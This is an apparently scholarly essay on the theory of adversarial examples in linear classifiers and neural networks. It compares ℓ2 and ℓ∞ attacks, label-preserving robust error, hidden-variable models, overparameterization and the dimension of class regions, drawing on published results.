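All three errors fell steadily as n/d grew. With very little data, the robust error and the consistent robust error were the same, because the model was barely aligned with the target and the label-preserving condition hardly restricted the attacker. With more data, the consistent robust error fell faster than the robust error. The curves don't show how much adversarial training contributed, because the group describes the training as non-robust in the caption but reports in the appendix that it tuned the training budget together with the ridge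 penalty.

ℓ2 attacks gave higher errors than ℓ∞ attacks at the same scaled budget. Vilucchio and colleagues take this as evidence that the shape of the attack matters beyond the size of the budget, but the scaling alone guarantees it. A scaled budget of 1 allows an ℓ∞ attacker to change each feature by 1/d, and a perturbation that does so everywhere has an ℓ2 norm of 1/√d, exactly the ℓ2 attacker's limit. The whole ℓ∞ ball therefore lies inside the ℓ2 ball.

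At the budgets commonly used on CIFAR-10, the order would be reversed for such a classifier. The scaled budgets are 27.7 for ℓ2 and 96.4 for ℓ∞. Even after multiplying the ℓ∞ budget by 0.80, the ℓ∞ attack changes the score 2.8 times as much as the ℓ2 attack.

### Misalignment that training can remove

When the features have equal variance and the labels are noiseless, the ordinary error of a linear classifier is the angle between w and t divided by 180 degrees. Any change in training that lowers this error therefore reduces the angle and raises the budget required for a consistent ℓ2 attack.

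Donhauser and colleagues adversarially trained logistic regression on 1,000 noiseless examples in 8,000 dimensions. Training until the classifier fitted every attacked example gave higher ordinary and robust error than adding a ridge penalty or stopping earlier. Some of the fully trained classifier's misalignment therefore came from the training method.

In the same group's regression results, a ridge penalty reduces error under attack by shrinking the weights. This benefit doesn't carry over to classifiers, because shrinking the weights doesn't change a classifier's predictions or margins. In the high-dimensional limit with n smaller than d, the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm has a correlation of √(n/d) with the target, or 0.5 when there are a quarter as many examples as dimensions. No ridge penalty improves on the direction of that fit, and a very strong one lowers the correlation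 from 0.5 to about 0.45.

Tuning can't remove the misalignment caused by too little data. When the target weights are continuously distributed, even the best estimate has an error that shrinks only in inverse proportion to n/d. Doubling an already plentiful dataset therefore roughly halves the angle and doubles the ratio of the consistent ℓ2 attack budget to the unrestricted one. An ordinary error of 5% corresponds to an angle of 9 degrees and a ratio of 6.4. At an error of 2.5%, the ratio is 12.7.

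Noise in the labels adds an error that has nothing to do with misalignment. In the formula of Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, the model's ordinary error is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\Big(\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\Big)$$

where c is the correlation of w with t and τ is the standard deviation of the label noise, measured in standard deviations of the target's score. With τ = 0.5, even a perfectly aligned model gets 15% of labels wrong. It has no consistent attacks, so its consistent boundary error is zero and its consistent robust error stays at 15% however large the budget.

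### Features with unequal variances

When the variances differ, the direction of the misalignment matters as well as its size. Vilucchio and colleagues gave the i-th direction a variance proportional to 1/i^β and kept the average variance at 1. The target depended only on the direction with the largest variance. They compared two models that each had a correlation of 0.5 with the target. One put the rest of its weight on the ten directions with the next-largest variances, and the other spread it over all the remaining directions.

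With β = 0, all variances are equal, and a consistent ℓ2 attack with ε = 1 exists for 61% of inputs under either model. With β = 1 and d = 1,024, the formula gives 9% for the first model and 12% for the second. The attacker can change the score by the same amount under both models, but the second model's scores vary less, so they lie closer to zero. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries are vulnerable for the same reason.

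The fall from 61% to around 10% depends on which direction the target uses. At β = 1, the target's direction has a variance of 136, so typical scores are much larger while the attacker's budget stays the same. If the target instead used the direction with the smallest variance, and the model's remaining weight lay on the ten next-smallest, a consistent attack would exist for 98% of inputs. Unequal variances therefore protect a model only if the features that determine the label also vary most.

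### What depends on the normal distribution

The existence condition and the identity between the two robust errors hold for any inputs, as does the finding that ℓ2 attacks do at least as well as ℓ∞ attacks at the same scaled budget. The exact percentages, the lower bound on the consistent robust error and the formulas for trained classifiers assume normally distributed inputs.

The effect of dimension in the first table needs less. For any distribution in which the score has mean zero and standard deviation s, Chebyshev's inequality gives

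$$\Pr(\text{a consistent attack exists})\ge 1-\Big(\frac{s}{\varepsilon D}\Big)^2$$

In the ℓ2 example with ε = 0.2, this guarantees consistent attacks for at least 67% of inputs at d = 100 and 97% at d = 1,000. It still requires uncorrelated features with variance 1/d. If a few directions account for most of the variance, as in photographs, s may not shrink as dimensions are added.

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues defend the assumption of normally distributed inputs by citing universality results, which show that many other high-dimensional inputs lead to the same errors. One reason is that a score that adds up many small, nearly independent contributions is close to normal. This argument fails when a few features dominate the score. It also fails when the classes form separate clusters, because a normal distribution centred on the boundary is densest at a score of zero. Suppose the scores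 of two equally common classes are centred on +3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can change a score by 1. An attack then exists for 2.3% of inputs, but the formula, applied to the overall standard deviation of 3.16, gives 25%.

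## Perturbing hidden variables and perturbing observed features

In the examples so far, the target rule and the classifier take the same numbers as input. This describes photographs poorly, because a photograph's content depends on the object, its pose and the lighting, while the classifier receives only pixel values. An attacker could turn the object slightly before the camera takes the picture, or edit the pixels afterwards. These two attacks have different perturbation sets, and a classifier can be robust to one but vulnerable to the other.

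### The hidden-variable model

Vilucchio and colleagues study this situation with k hidden (or latent) variables z and d observed features x. The target's score is t·z, so the label depends only on the hidden variables. The classifier receives x = Fz + u, where F is a fixed matrix with d rows and k columns and u is random noise. It has one weight for each feature, collected in the vector θ, and its score is

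$$\theta\cdot x=(F^\top\theta)\cdot z+\theta\cdot u$$

The vector Fᵀθ holds the weights that the classifier gives, in effect, to the hidden variables.

A hidden perturbation δ moves the features by Fδ and leaves the noise unchanged. When d is larger than k, these movements fill only a k-dimensional subspace of feature space. A ball of hidden perturbations therefore becomes a flat set in feature space, stretched in some directions and squeezed in others. An ℓ2 ball of radius ε becomes an ellipsoid whose half-axes are ε times the singular values of F, the factors by which F stretches vectors along its principal directions.

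The perturbation changes the score by θ·Fδ = (Fᵀθ)·δ, so the earlier formulas apply with Fᵀθ in place of w. An unrestricted hidden attacker can change the score by ε‖Fᵀθ‖p*. An attacker who must also keep the target's score fixed needs t·δ = 0, and a consistent hidden attack exists exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\min_\nu\|F^\top\theta-\nu t\|_{p^*}\ge|\theta\cdot x|$$

If Fᵀθ is a multiple of t, no budget is enough. The classifier may still make mistakes, because the noise can push its score to the wrong side of zero.

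When there are fewer features than hidden variables, the classifier may be unable to make Fᵀθ a multiple of t. Suppose t = (1, 1, 1) and the two features are noisy copies of the first two hidden variables. The third entry of Fᵀθ is zero for every θ. With θ = (1, 1), a consistent ℓ2 attacker can change the score by √(2/3), or about 0.82, per unit of budget. The attacker lowers z1 and z2 by the same amount and raises z3, which neither feature measures, by twice that amount.

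If z and u are normally distributed, the existence probability has the same form as before, 2Φ(εD/s) − 1. D is now the minimum in the condition above, and s is the standard deviation of θ·x. Vilucchio and colleagues give each hidden variable a variance of 1/k and the noise in each feature a variance of 1/d, so that

$$s^2=\frac{\|F^\top\theta\|_2^2}{k}+\frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{d}$$

### Three attackers on one classifier

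Take two hidden variables and three features. The first feature is a noisy copy of z1, the second is a noisy copy of z2, and the third is pure noise. The label depends on z1 alone, so t = (1, 0). A classifier with θ = (1, 2, 2) has Fᵀθ = (1, 2). For an input with a score of 6, the ℓ2 attackers compare as follows:

| Attacker | Largest score change per unit of budget | Best direction | Smallest budget |
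|---|---|---|---|
| Changes z, keeps the target's score | 2 | (0, 1) in z | 3 |
| Changes z freely | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (1, 2)/√5 in z | 2.68 |
| Changes x freely | 3 | (1, 2, 2)/3 in x | 2 |

The feature attacker looks strongest, but the order depends on the units of z. If we measure the hidden variables in units twice as large, every number in z halves and every entry of F doubles, while the inputs, labels and classifier stay the same. A hidden budget of 1 now allows a perturbation twice as large as before, so the two hidden attackers can change the score by 4 and 4.47 per unit of budget, compared with 3 for the feature attacker.

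Comparing the two spaces therefore requires a common unit. One option is to measure a hidden perturbation δ by the length of Fδ, the change it causes in the features. The hidden attacker is then a feature attacker confined to a subspace, so it can never be stronger than an attacker who can change the features freely. In ℓ2, the power of the unrestricted hidden attacker is the length of θ's projection onto that subspace, which is √5 here regardless of the scale of F.

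Another option is to express each budget as a fraction of the typical length of z or x. In Vilucchio and colleagues' setting with d ≥ k, these lengths are about 1 and √2, so a 10% budget is 0.1 for the hidden attacker and 0.14 for the feature attacker. If F stretches some directions more than others, no single conversion factor works for every perturbation, because a hidden step of length 1 can have any length in feature space between the smallest and largest singular values of F.

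### When a change to the features preserves the label

In this model, z determines the label before an attacker changes any features, just as tampering with a thermometer doesn't change whether the patient has a fever. On this reading, every feature attack preserves the label, so the consistent robust error for feature attacks equals the robust error, and the attacker in the example can use the full 3 per unit.

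Often, though, someone judges the label from x. People who label photographs see only the pixels, not the scene. In the example, a judge who wants to know z1 would look at the first feature, because the other two carry no information about it. The attacker then has to leave the first feature alone and can change the score by √(2² + 2²) = √8, or about 2.83, per unit.

More generally, suppose the judge uses the best linear estimate of t·z. If the noise variance is r times the variance of each hidden variable, this estimate is g·x with

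$$g=F\,(F^\top F+rI)^{-1}\,t$$

where I is the identity matrix. A feature attack that leaves the judge's score unchanged exists exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\min_\nu\|\theta-\nu g\|_{p^*}\ge|\theta\cdot x|$$

The judge's labels sometimes differ from the true labels. If signal and noise have the same variance in the example, the first feature and z1 have opposite signs for 25% of inputs.

Vilucchio and colleagues focus on hidden attacks and write that feature attacks would lead to an analysis similar to the one without hidden variables. This is right if the judge determines the label, with its rule g in place of t. If z itself determines the label, the constraint disappears, and whether an attack exists depends only on the dual norm of θ.

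### Weight on features that carry no signal

The third feature in the example contains only noise, so the weight on it contributes nothing to Fᵀθ. The same is true of any part of θ that Fᵀ maps to zero. A hidden attacker can't exploit this part of θ, but it adds noise that spreads the scores out and leaves fewer of them close to zero. A feature attacker can change the noise-only features directly, so the same weight makes that attacker stronger.

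The table shows both effects for θ = (1, 2, c), where every hidden variable and every noise term has variance 1 and both attackers have an ℓ2 budget of 1:

| Weight c on the noise-only feature | Inputs with a consistent hidden attack | Inputs with a feature attack | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 52% | 40% |
| 2 | 41% | 58% | 41% |
| 10 | 15% | 67% | 47% |

Vilucchio and colleagues name two ways to make consistent hidden attacks rarer: aligning Fᵀθ with the target, and putting most of θ's length on directions without signal. They relate the second to benign overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data with little harm to its predictions on new inputs. But the table shows that this protection can come with lower accuracy. At c = 10, hidden attacks fail mostly because noise already determines the model's prediction.

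Spreading the weight over many features with little noise in each reduces the loss of accuracy. With a noise variance of 1/d, weights of length r on noise-only features add only r²/d to the variance of the score. These weights also provide hardly any protection against hidden attacks, because that protection comes from the same noise. The feature attacker's advantage does not shrink, because it depends on r and not on how noisy the features are.

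### What adding features does to a trained classifier

A model is overparameterized here when it has more observed features, and so more weights, than there are hidden variables. To find out how overparameterization affects hidden attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues combined adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks with a ridge penalty, and tuned both for each setting. They derived the errors for large n, k and d with fixed ratios, where n is the number of training examples. Simulations with 500 hidden variables agreed with the theory.

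More training data lowered all the errors. As features were added over the plotted range, the robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed roughly constant or rose slightly, while the consistent robust error fell, and fell faster with more data. No single number of features was best for every amount of data.

A much simpler classifier shows how these trends can go in opposite directions. Multiply each training input by its label and add up the results to get θ. Training with a ridge penalty approaches this direction as the penalty grows. Let F copy the hidden variables into the first k features and leave the other d − k with noise only, as in Vilucchio and colleagues' main setting. For noiseless labels and large n, k and d, the squared correlation between the model's score and the target's is

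$$c^2=\frac{2\alpha/\pi}{(2\alpha/\pi)(1+\gamma)+1+3\gamma}$$

where α = n/k and γ = k/d. With a scaled ℓ2 budget of ε√k = 1 and two training examples per hidden variable, the errors under hidden attack are:

| Features per hidden variable | Ordinary error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 23.2% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| 2 | 31.9% | 25.2% | 57.1% | 65.9% |
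| 10 | 25.9% | 29.2% | 55.1% | 68.6% |
| Limit of many | 23.1% | 31.4% | 54.5% | 70.1% |

The total amount of noise doesn't depend on d, so adding features leaves less noise in each informative feature. The classifier then makes fewer mistakes on clean inputs, which gives the attacker more correct answers to change. Its scores also vary less, which puts more of them within the attacker's reach. The consistent robust error still goes down, because the ordinary error falls by more than the consistent boundary error rises.

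With less data, the effect reverses. With one training example for every four hidden variables, the consistent robust error rises from 70% with one feature per hidden variable to 75% in the limit of many features per hidden variable.

With two examples per hidden variable and the same budget of 1/√k, an attacker who perturbs the features can change the score by 0.71 standard deviations when d = k, the same as an unrestricted attacker on the hidden variables. As the number of features grows, the change rises toward 1.20 standard deviations for the feature attacker and 1.00 for the hidden-variable attacker. The difference comes from the weight on features without signal.

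### Does the trend reverse?

Vilucchio and colleagues predict that the trends in both consistent errors eventually reverse. For logistic loss, noiseless labels, and ℓ2 attacks in both training and evaluation, they derive that the consistent robust error rises and the consistent boundary error falls when d becomes extremely large compared with n. They suggest that such a reversal may help explain why studies of large neural networks disagree about overparameterization.

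This prediction rests on formulas in which the correlation between the model's score and the target's shrinks towards zero as √(k/d), so the ordinary error climbs back to 50%. The summing classifier, which is the limit of logistic training under a strong ridge penalty, gives a reason to doubt the prediction. With two examples per hidden variable, its correlation rises from 0.44 at d = k to 0.75 as d/k grows without bound.

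The same should hold for weaker penalties. As d grows, the noise in the informative features vanishes, and the noise vectors of different training examples become nearly perpendicular. The classifier can use these vectors to fit individual examples, but this barely changes its scores for new inputs. The noise then acts much like a ridge penalty of fixed strength, so the errors should level off rather than reverse direction.

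### Checks with a neural network and with images

Vilucchio and colleagues repeated the test with a two-layer neural network of 256 hidden units in place of the linear classifier. They kept 1,000 hidden variables, increased the number of features from 1,000 to 16,000, and used two to four training examples per hidden variable. The attacker could change z by at most 0.05 in ℓ2, a scaled budget of about 1.6. For the consistent errors, the attacker also had to keep the target's score fixed. The robust error and the consistent boundary error rose with the number of features, while the consistent robust error fell because accuracy on clean inputs improved. The network learned from the same artificial data as the linear classifier, so the test doesn't cover other learning problems. It also relies on a search for attacks, which may miss some.

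Another test used MNIST images of 0s and 1s and Fashion-MNIST images of sandals and ankle boots. The consistent boundary error again rose with the number of features. The consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data, as it does for the summing classifier.

These tests use real images. The hidden variables are the cosines and sines of 392 random combinations of the pixels, 784 numbers in all. A linear classifier trained on these numbers supplies the labels, which replace the real ones. An attack changes the cosines and sines directly instead of the pixels. Most such changes produce values that no image could, because the squares of a matching cosine and sine no longer add up to 1.

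The paper's conclusion changed between versions. According to the abstract of a 2025 version, models become more vulnerable to label-preserving perturbations as they become more overparameterized, although that version's introduction noted that the consistent robust error can improve. In the 2026 version, the effect depends on the error measured and on the degree of overparameterization. The 2025 abstract's claim holds for the consistent boundary error over the tested range, but not for the consistent robust error.

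Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, reached a more pessimistic result for regression. They studied random-features models, two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, and derived an exact formula for the error under attack after adversarial training. Heavy overparameterization can increase this error. The attacker changes the input, which the first layer turns into many features, so the input corresponds to z and the attack resembles one on hidden variables. Their result is closest to the rising robust error above, because it doesn't require the attack to preserve a target score.

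Random-features networks and the hidden-variable model are not fully equivalent under attack. Vilucchio and colleagues cite results showing that training on one is equivalent to training on the other when the dimensions are large. But part of what the hidden-variable model treats as independent noise is a nonlinear function of the input in the network. An attacker who changes the input therefore changes that part too, whereas an attack on the hidden variables does not change the noise.

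### Low-dimensional data and the trade-off with accuracy

Adversarial training often makes a classifier less accurate on clean inputs. For some kinds of data this tradeoff is unavoidable, because no classifier has both the lowest ordinary error and the lowest robust error. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Latent Models*, asked whether the tradeoff disappears when a few hidden variables generate many features. Their attacker changes the features and can create inputs that the hidden variables could not produce.

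In the simplest case they consider, x = Fz without noise. The hidden variables of the two classes are centred on μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every direction, and the classes are equally common. The most accurate classifier has weights θ = F(FᵀF)⁻¹μ, which makes Fᵀθ equal to μ. Write σmin for the smallest singular value of F. For p ≥ 2, an attack can change the score by at most

$$\varepsilon\|\theta\|_{p^*}\le\varepsilon\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}\,\|\theta\|_2\le\frac{\varepsilon\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}}{\sigma_{\min}}\,\|\mu\|_2$$

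Within each class the score has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖2, so the attack can shift it by at most εd^(1/2−1/p)/σmin standard deviations. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that if this ratio goes to zero as d grows, the share of correct predictions that an attack can make wrong also goes to zero. The classifier that is most accurate without an attack is then also nearly optimal under attack. They prove the same for labels that follow a model such as logistic regression, and for features that pass through a sufficiently steep increasing function.

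Suppose that F stretches all hidden directions equally and that each feature has a variance of about 1 within each class. Then σmin is √(d/k). If μ has length 2, the lowest possible ordinary error is 2.3%. Under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 1, the classifier that achieves this error has a robust error of 15.9% when d = k and 2.9% when there are 100 features per hidden variable.

Part of this improvement comes from the units. Adding features of fixed variance lengthens the input roughly as √d, so a fixed ℓ2 budget becomes a smaller share of it. If the attacker may instead change the input by a share a of its typical length, the attack is worth about a√k standard deviations, and d drops out. A small number of hidden variables still helps. With a = 5%, the attack is worth 1.4 standard deviations for k = 784 but only 0.19 for k = 14. (MNIST images have 784 pixels, and Javanmard and Mehrabi cite an estimate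 that they vary in about 14 dimensions.)

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, give an example that seems to point the other way. The task is to predict a normally distributed number y from d features, each equal to y/√d plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Giving every feature a weight of 1/√d leads to an average squared error of only 1/d. To see what an attack does, they prove that the average squared error under attack is between one and two times

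$$R+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_{p^*}^2$$

where R is the error without an attack. The weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of √d. Against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.1, the error is therefore at least 1.01 for 100 features, slightly worse than always predicting zero, and at least 100 for 10,000 features. Against an ℓ2 attacker with the same ε, it falls from at least 0.02 to at most 0.0121.

The two results agree once the features are scaled the same way. Ribeiro and Schön keep the typical length of the input fixed, so each feature shrinks as they add more, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 becomes very large relative to each feature. With y as the only hidden variable, σmin is 1, and Javanmard and Mehrabi's ratio is ε√d, which grows with d. If each feature kept its size instead, σmin would be √d and the ratio would stay at ε, so adding features would neither help nor harm the ℓ∞ attacker.

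Ribeiro and Schön also trained regression models on data generated from hidden variables. As the number of features grew beyond the number of training examples, the ordinary error and the error under ℓ2 attack fell, while the error under ℓ∞ attack rose. They used the exact fit whose weights had the smallest ℓ2 norm. Adding features reduces this norm but not the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Vilucchio and colleagues found no such improvement in the robust error of classifiers when the attack perturbs the hidden variables, and smaller weights alone don't protect classifiers.

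### Which classifiers benefit from low-dimensional data

A classifier can be vulnerable even when the data have few hidden variables. Javanmard and Mehrabi give the example of a classifier that uses only the sign of the first feature. If every feature has a standard deviation of about 1, an attacker with a fixed budget can make at least a fixed share of its correct answers wrong, however large d/k is. Nearly all of the squared length of its weight vector, a share of about 1 − k/d, lies in directions that carry no signal. The best classifier puts no weight on those directions and averages over all the features.

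Adversarial training can find such weights without knowing F. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove this for linear classifiers trained against ℓ2 attacks on noiseless features. Training inputs have no component in the signal-free directions, so putting weight on those directions would make the attacker stronger without improving the fit. In simulations with 100 features and 300 training examples, the boundary error also fell to about zero when the features were nonlinear functions of the hidden variables. The argument about signal-free directions fails with noisy features, because the classifier can use the noise to fit individual training examples.

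The theorem also needs F to preserve every hidden direction well enough, which is why σmin appears in it. Take two hidden variables with μ = (1, 1), and let the features be z1 and 0.1z2. The most accurate classifier has to multiply the second feature by 10 to make full use of it, and an attacker benefits from the same factor. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.2:

| Weights | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
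| (1, 10) | 7.9% | 50.3% |
| (1, 0) | 15.9% | 21.2% |

Ignoring the second feature doubles the ordinary error but more than halves the robust error, so the trade-off returns even though the data still have only two hidden dimensions.

Javanmard and Mehrabi tested the theory on artificial digits, for which they could compute the most accurate classifier. They fitted mixtures of low-dimensional normal distributions to MNIST 0s and 6s and generated new images from them. They attacked one 6 from each of three mixtures, which had 1, 10 and 100 hidden dimensions per component. The attacks succeeded at ℓ2 budgets of 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively. On 1,000 test images with a budget of 12, the boundary error fell towards zero as the number of hidden dimensions decreased.

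These budgets are very large. An all-black and an all-white MNIST image are only 28 apart, and Gilmer and colleagues found errors at an average distance of 1.3 for an ordinary network on real digits. Javanmard and Mehrabi designed their attacks on a separate neural network and tried them on the most accurate classifier, so smaller perturbations that fool this classifier may well exist. Each of the three budgets also comes from a single image.

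## From linear classifiers to neural networks

Near an input x, the gradient ∇f(x) of a neural network's score f plays the part of the weights w. Putting this gradient into the margin formula gives the local margin:

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_{p^*}}$$

With several classes, f is the predicted class's score minus a rival's score. The local margin only estimates the size of the smallest successful perturbation, and the estimate can be far too large or far too small.

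### When the local margin is reliable

The error of the linear approximation depends on how much the gradient changes on the way to x + δ. By Hölder's inequality,

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta|\le\|\delta\|_p\max_{\|v\|_p\le\|\delta\|_p}\|\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x)\|_{p^*}$$

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) uses the ℓ2 version. If the gradient changes by at most a fraction c of its dual norm within a ball whose radius is somewhat larger than the local margin, the smallest successful perturbation is between 1/(1 + c) and 1/(1 − c) times the local margin. For c = 10%, it differs from the local margin by at most about 11%.

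In a ReLU network, whose hidden units replace negative numbers with zero, the gradient stays constant until some unit switches on or off, then jumps. The local margin is exact if no unit switches within the ball, and a few switches among thousands of units usually introduce little error. Dohmatob and colleagues observed nearly constant gradients around the inputs of fully trained ReLU networks. Nearly constant gradients would also explain why the linear scaling law for subspaces worked on ResNet50.

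Strong curvature can make the local margin too large, as in the earlier example of 1 − x². Vanishing gradients cause much bigger errors. The score tanh(10x) is almost flat at x = 1, so its local margin there is about 12 million, although the boundary is only 1 away. The score 10x has the same boundary and gives the correct margin of 1. It is therefore safer to compute the margin from a network's raw scores than from its probabilities, which flatten near 0 and 1.

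The local margin can also be too small. The score 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x) has a slope of 10 at x = 0, which gives a local margin of 0.1. But the score never falls below 0.99, so no attack exists at any budget.

Training can also create misleading gradients. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) recounts that networks trained against one-step gradient attacks became fairly robust to them but still failed against multi-step attacks. Salvatore and colleagues take the greater success of multi-step attacks as a sign that local non-linearity matters, contrary to the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

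### A guaranteed bound

To rule out attacks, one needs the largest gradient in the ball instead of the gradient at x. Let G(r) be the largest dual norm of the gradient within an ℓp distance r of x. On the straight line from x to x + δ, the score can change by at most G(r)‖δ‖p. No perturbation of size r or less can therefore change the class if

$$r\,G(r)<|f(x)|$$

For a linear classifier, G(r) is always ‖w‖p*, so this condition gives the exact margin. For 1 − x² at x = 0.1, it guarantees safety up to a distance of 0.655, while the true distance to the boundary is 0.9. For tanh(10x) at x = 1, it guarantees safety only up to about 0.83, short of the true distance of 1, because the ball reaches the steep part of the curve.

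Computing G(r) for a large network is hard because the gradient can take a different value for every combination of active units. For ℓ2 attacks, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an easily computed upper limit. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. This limit can be very loose. In a random network with five hidden layers as wide as the input and the usual weight scaling, each hidden layer has a spectral norm of about 2, but the gradient typically shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer because half the units are off. The product is about 180 times the typical gradient norm, so the guaranteed budget is about 1/180 of the local margin.

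### Networks with random weights

For a linear classifier with random weights, the typical ℓ2 margin is about ‖x‖/√d. Daniely and Schacham proved a similar result for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before (*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). For any fixed non-zero input x, the probability that there is an attack of size ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, approaches 1 as d grows.

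In the proof, the input has length √d and the score is at most about √(log d). Within a distance proportional to √(log d), few of the clearly active units switch off, and those that remain keep the gradient's length above a constant. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore reaches the boundary within that distance. The proof allows the gradient to change direction along the way, so it doesn't require the network to be nearly linear.

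Bubeck and colleagues showed that a single straight step is enough to cross the decision boundary of a random two-layer network, even one with more hidden units than input dimensions. With a smooth activation function and an input of length √d, the score and the length of the gradient are both around 1. The gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance, again up to logarithmic factors, so a step of length about 1 crosses the boundary before the gradient changes much. For ReLU networks, the step can also go in a direction that doesn't depend on the input, so a random network has universal perturbations. The ReLU proof doesn't cover widths close to d or exponential in d.

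Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to any fixed depth. With probability at least 1 − q, a step along the gradient changes the sign of the score, and the size of the step is at most

$$c\,\|x\|\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/q)}{d}}$$

where c grows exponentially with depth. The depth has to stay fixed as d grows. When it grows as a suitable power of d, the network's output can be nearly constant, and then it has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that the relative size of the attack also goes to zero for a wider range of activation functions.

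These theorems describe a limit that real networks may be far from. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that every layer has more than (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width (counting the input) and C is an unspecified constant. If C is at least 1, a network with one hidden layer and 150,528 inputs would need more than 10^250 units. The observed scaling may hold at ordinary widths, but the theorem doesn't establish it there.

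These results are all for ℓ2. The gradient of such a random ReLU network points in a uniformly random direction, so the local margin suggests that the ℓ∞ budget is about 1.25/√d times the ℓ2 budget, as for a random linear classifier.

### Why training doesn't remove the attacks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that a property of random networks may disappear in training. They studied two-layer ReLU networks on a small dataset whose examples all have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other.

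A robust network exists for such data, with one hidden unit per example. Each unit is active near its own example and off near all the others. If the examples are exactly orthogonal, a successful attack on any of them must have an ℓ2 norm of at least about √d/4, or 13.9 for d = 3,072.

When gradient descent with very small steps minimizes the logistic loss and reaches a point where every training example is classified correctly, the network's weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing their ℓ2 norm while giving every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues prove that for all such networks, whatever their width, adding or subtracting the same multiple of y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ flips the predicted label of every training example, where m is the number of examples. If the classes are balanced, this perturbation has an ℓ2 norm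 of at most a constant times √(d/m).

A linear classifier has a margin of the same order. The smallest weights that give m orthogonal examples the scores +1 and −1 are

$$w=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^m y_ix_i$$

and the resulting ℓ2 margin is √(d/m). With 1,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, it is 1.75. Up to a constant, training thus makes the two-layer network as fragile as a linear classifier, although its hidden units could have made it much more robust. For linear classifiers, a small ℓ2 norm of the weights means a large ℓ2 margin, but for two-layer networks it doesn't.

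The theorem applies to at most about d/3 examples when they are orthogonal, and fewer when they aren't, so it doesn't cover a dataset as large as CIFAR-10. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation flipped the classification of almost every example, even in datasets with many more examples than input dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that, for data in well-separated clusters, training gives networks that do well on new inputs but are not robust, even though robust networks exist.

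Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, after scaling every image to length 28, which makes ‖x‖/√d equal to 1. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, gradient descent found an attack within a few units of the original image.

### How many dimensions a class region has

Salvatore and colleagues proposed another explanation, based on the shape of a whole class region. They defined the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9.

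To sample from it, they start with an image of uniform random noise and take gradient steps that raise the probability of the class. They clip pixel values to [0, 1] and stop once the probability exceeds 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions:

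$$\frac{(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

It equals d if the variance is the same in every direction and 1 if all the variance lies along one line. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become closer to equal as the dimension grows. The median ratio of the second distance to the first is about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so its large values are only lower bounds.

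| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region of a standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Class region of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Natural images of one ImageNet class | about 20 | not measured |
| Class region of a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet | over 130,000 of 150,528 | not measured |

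For ImageNet, the group lowered the probability threshold to 0.8. They also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, and required a much higher score than photographs normally get with matching text. The participation ratio was over 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions comes close to every image. They illustrate this with a k-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point of the pixel cube. If R is the root mean square of its half-axes, the expected squared ℓ2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

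$$\frac{d-k}{6}+\max\Big(0,\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{6}}-R\Big)^2$$

The first term comes from the d − k directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. The second term is the distance left within the ellipsoid's k dimensions if we treat the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R.

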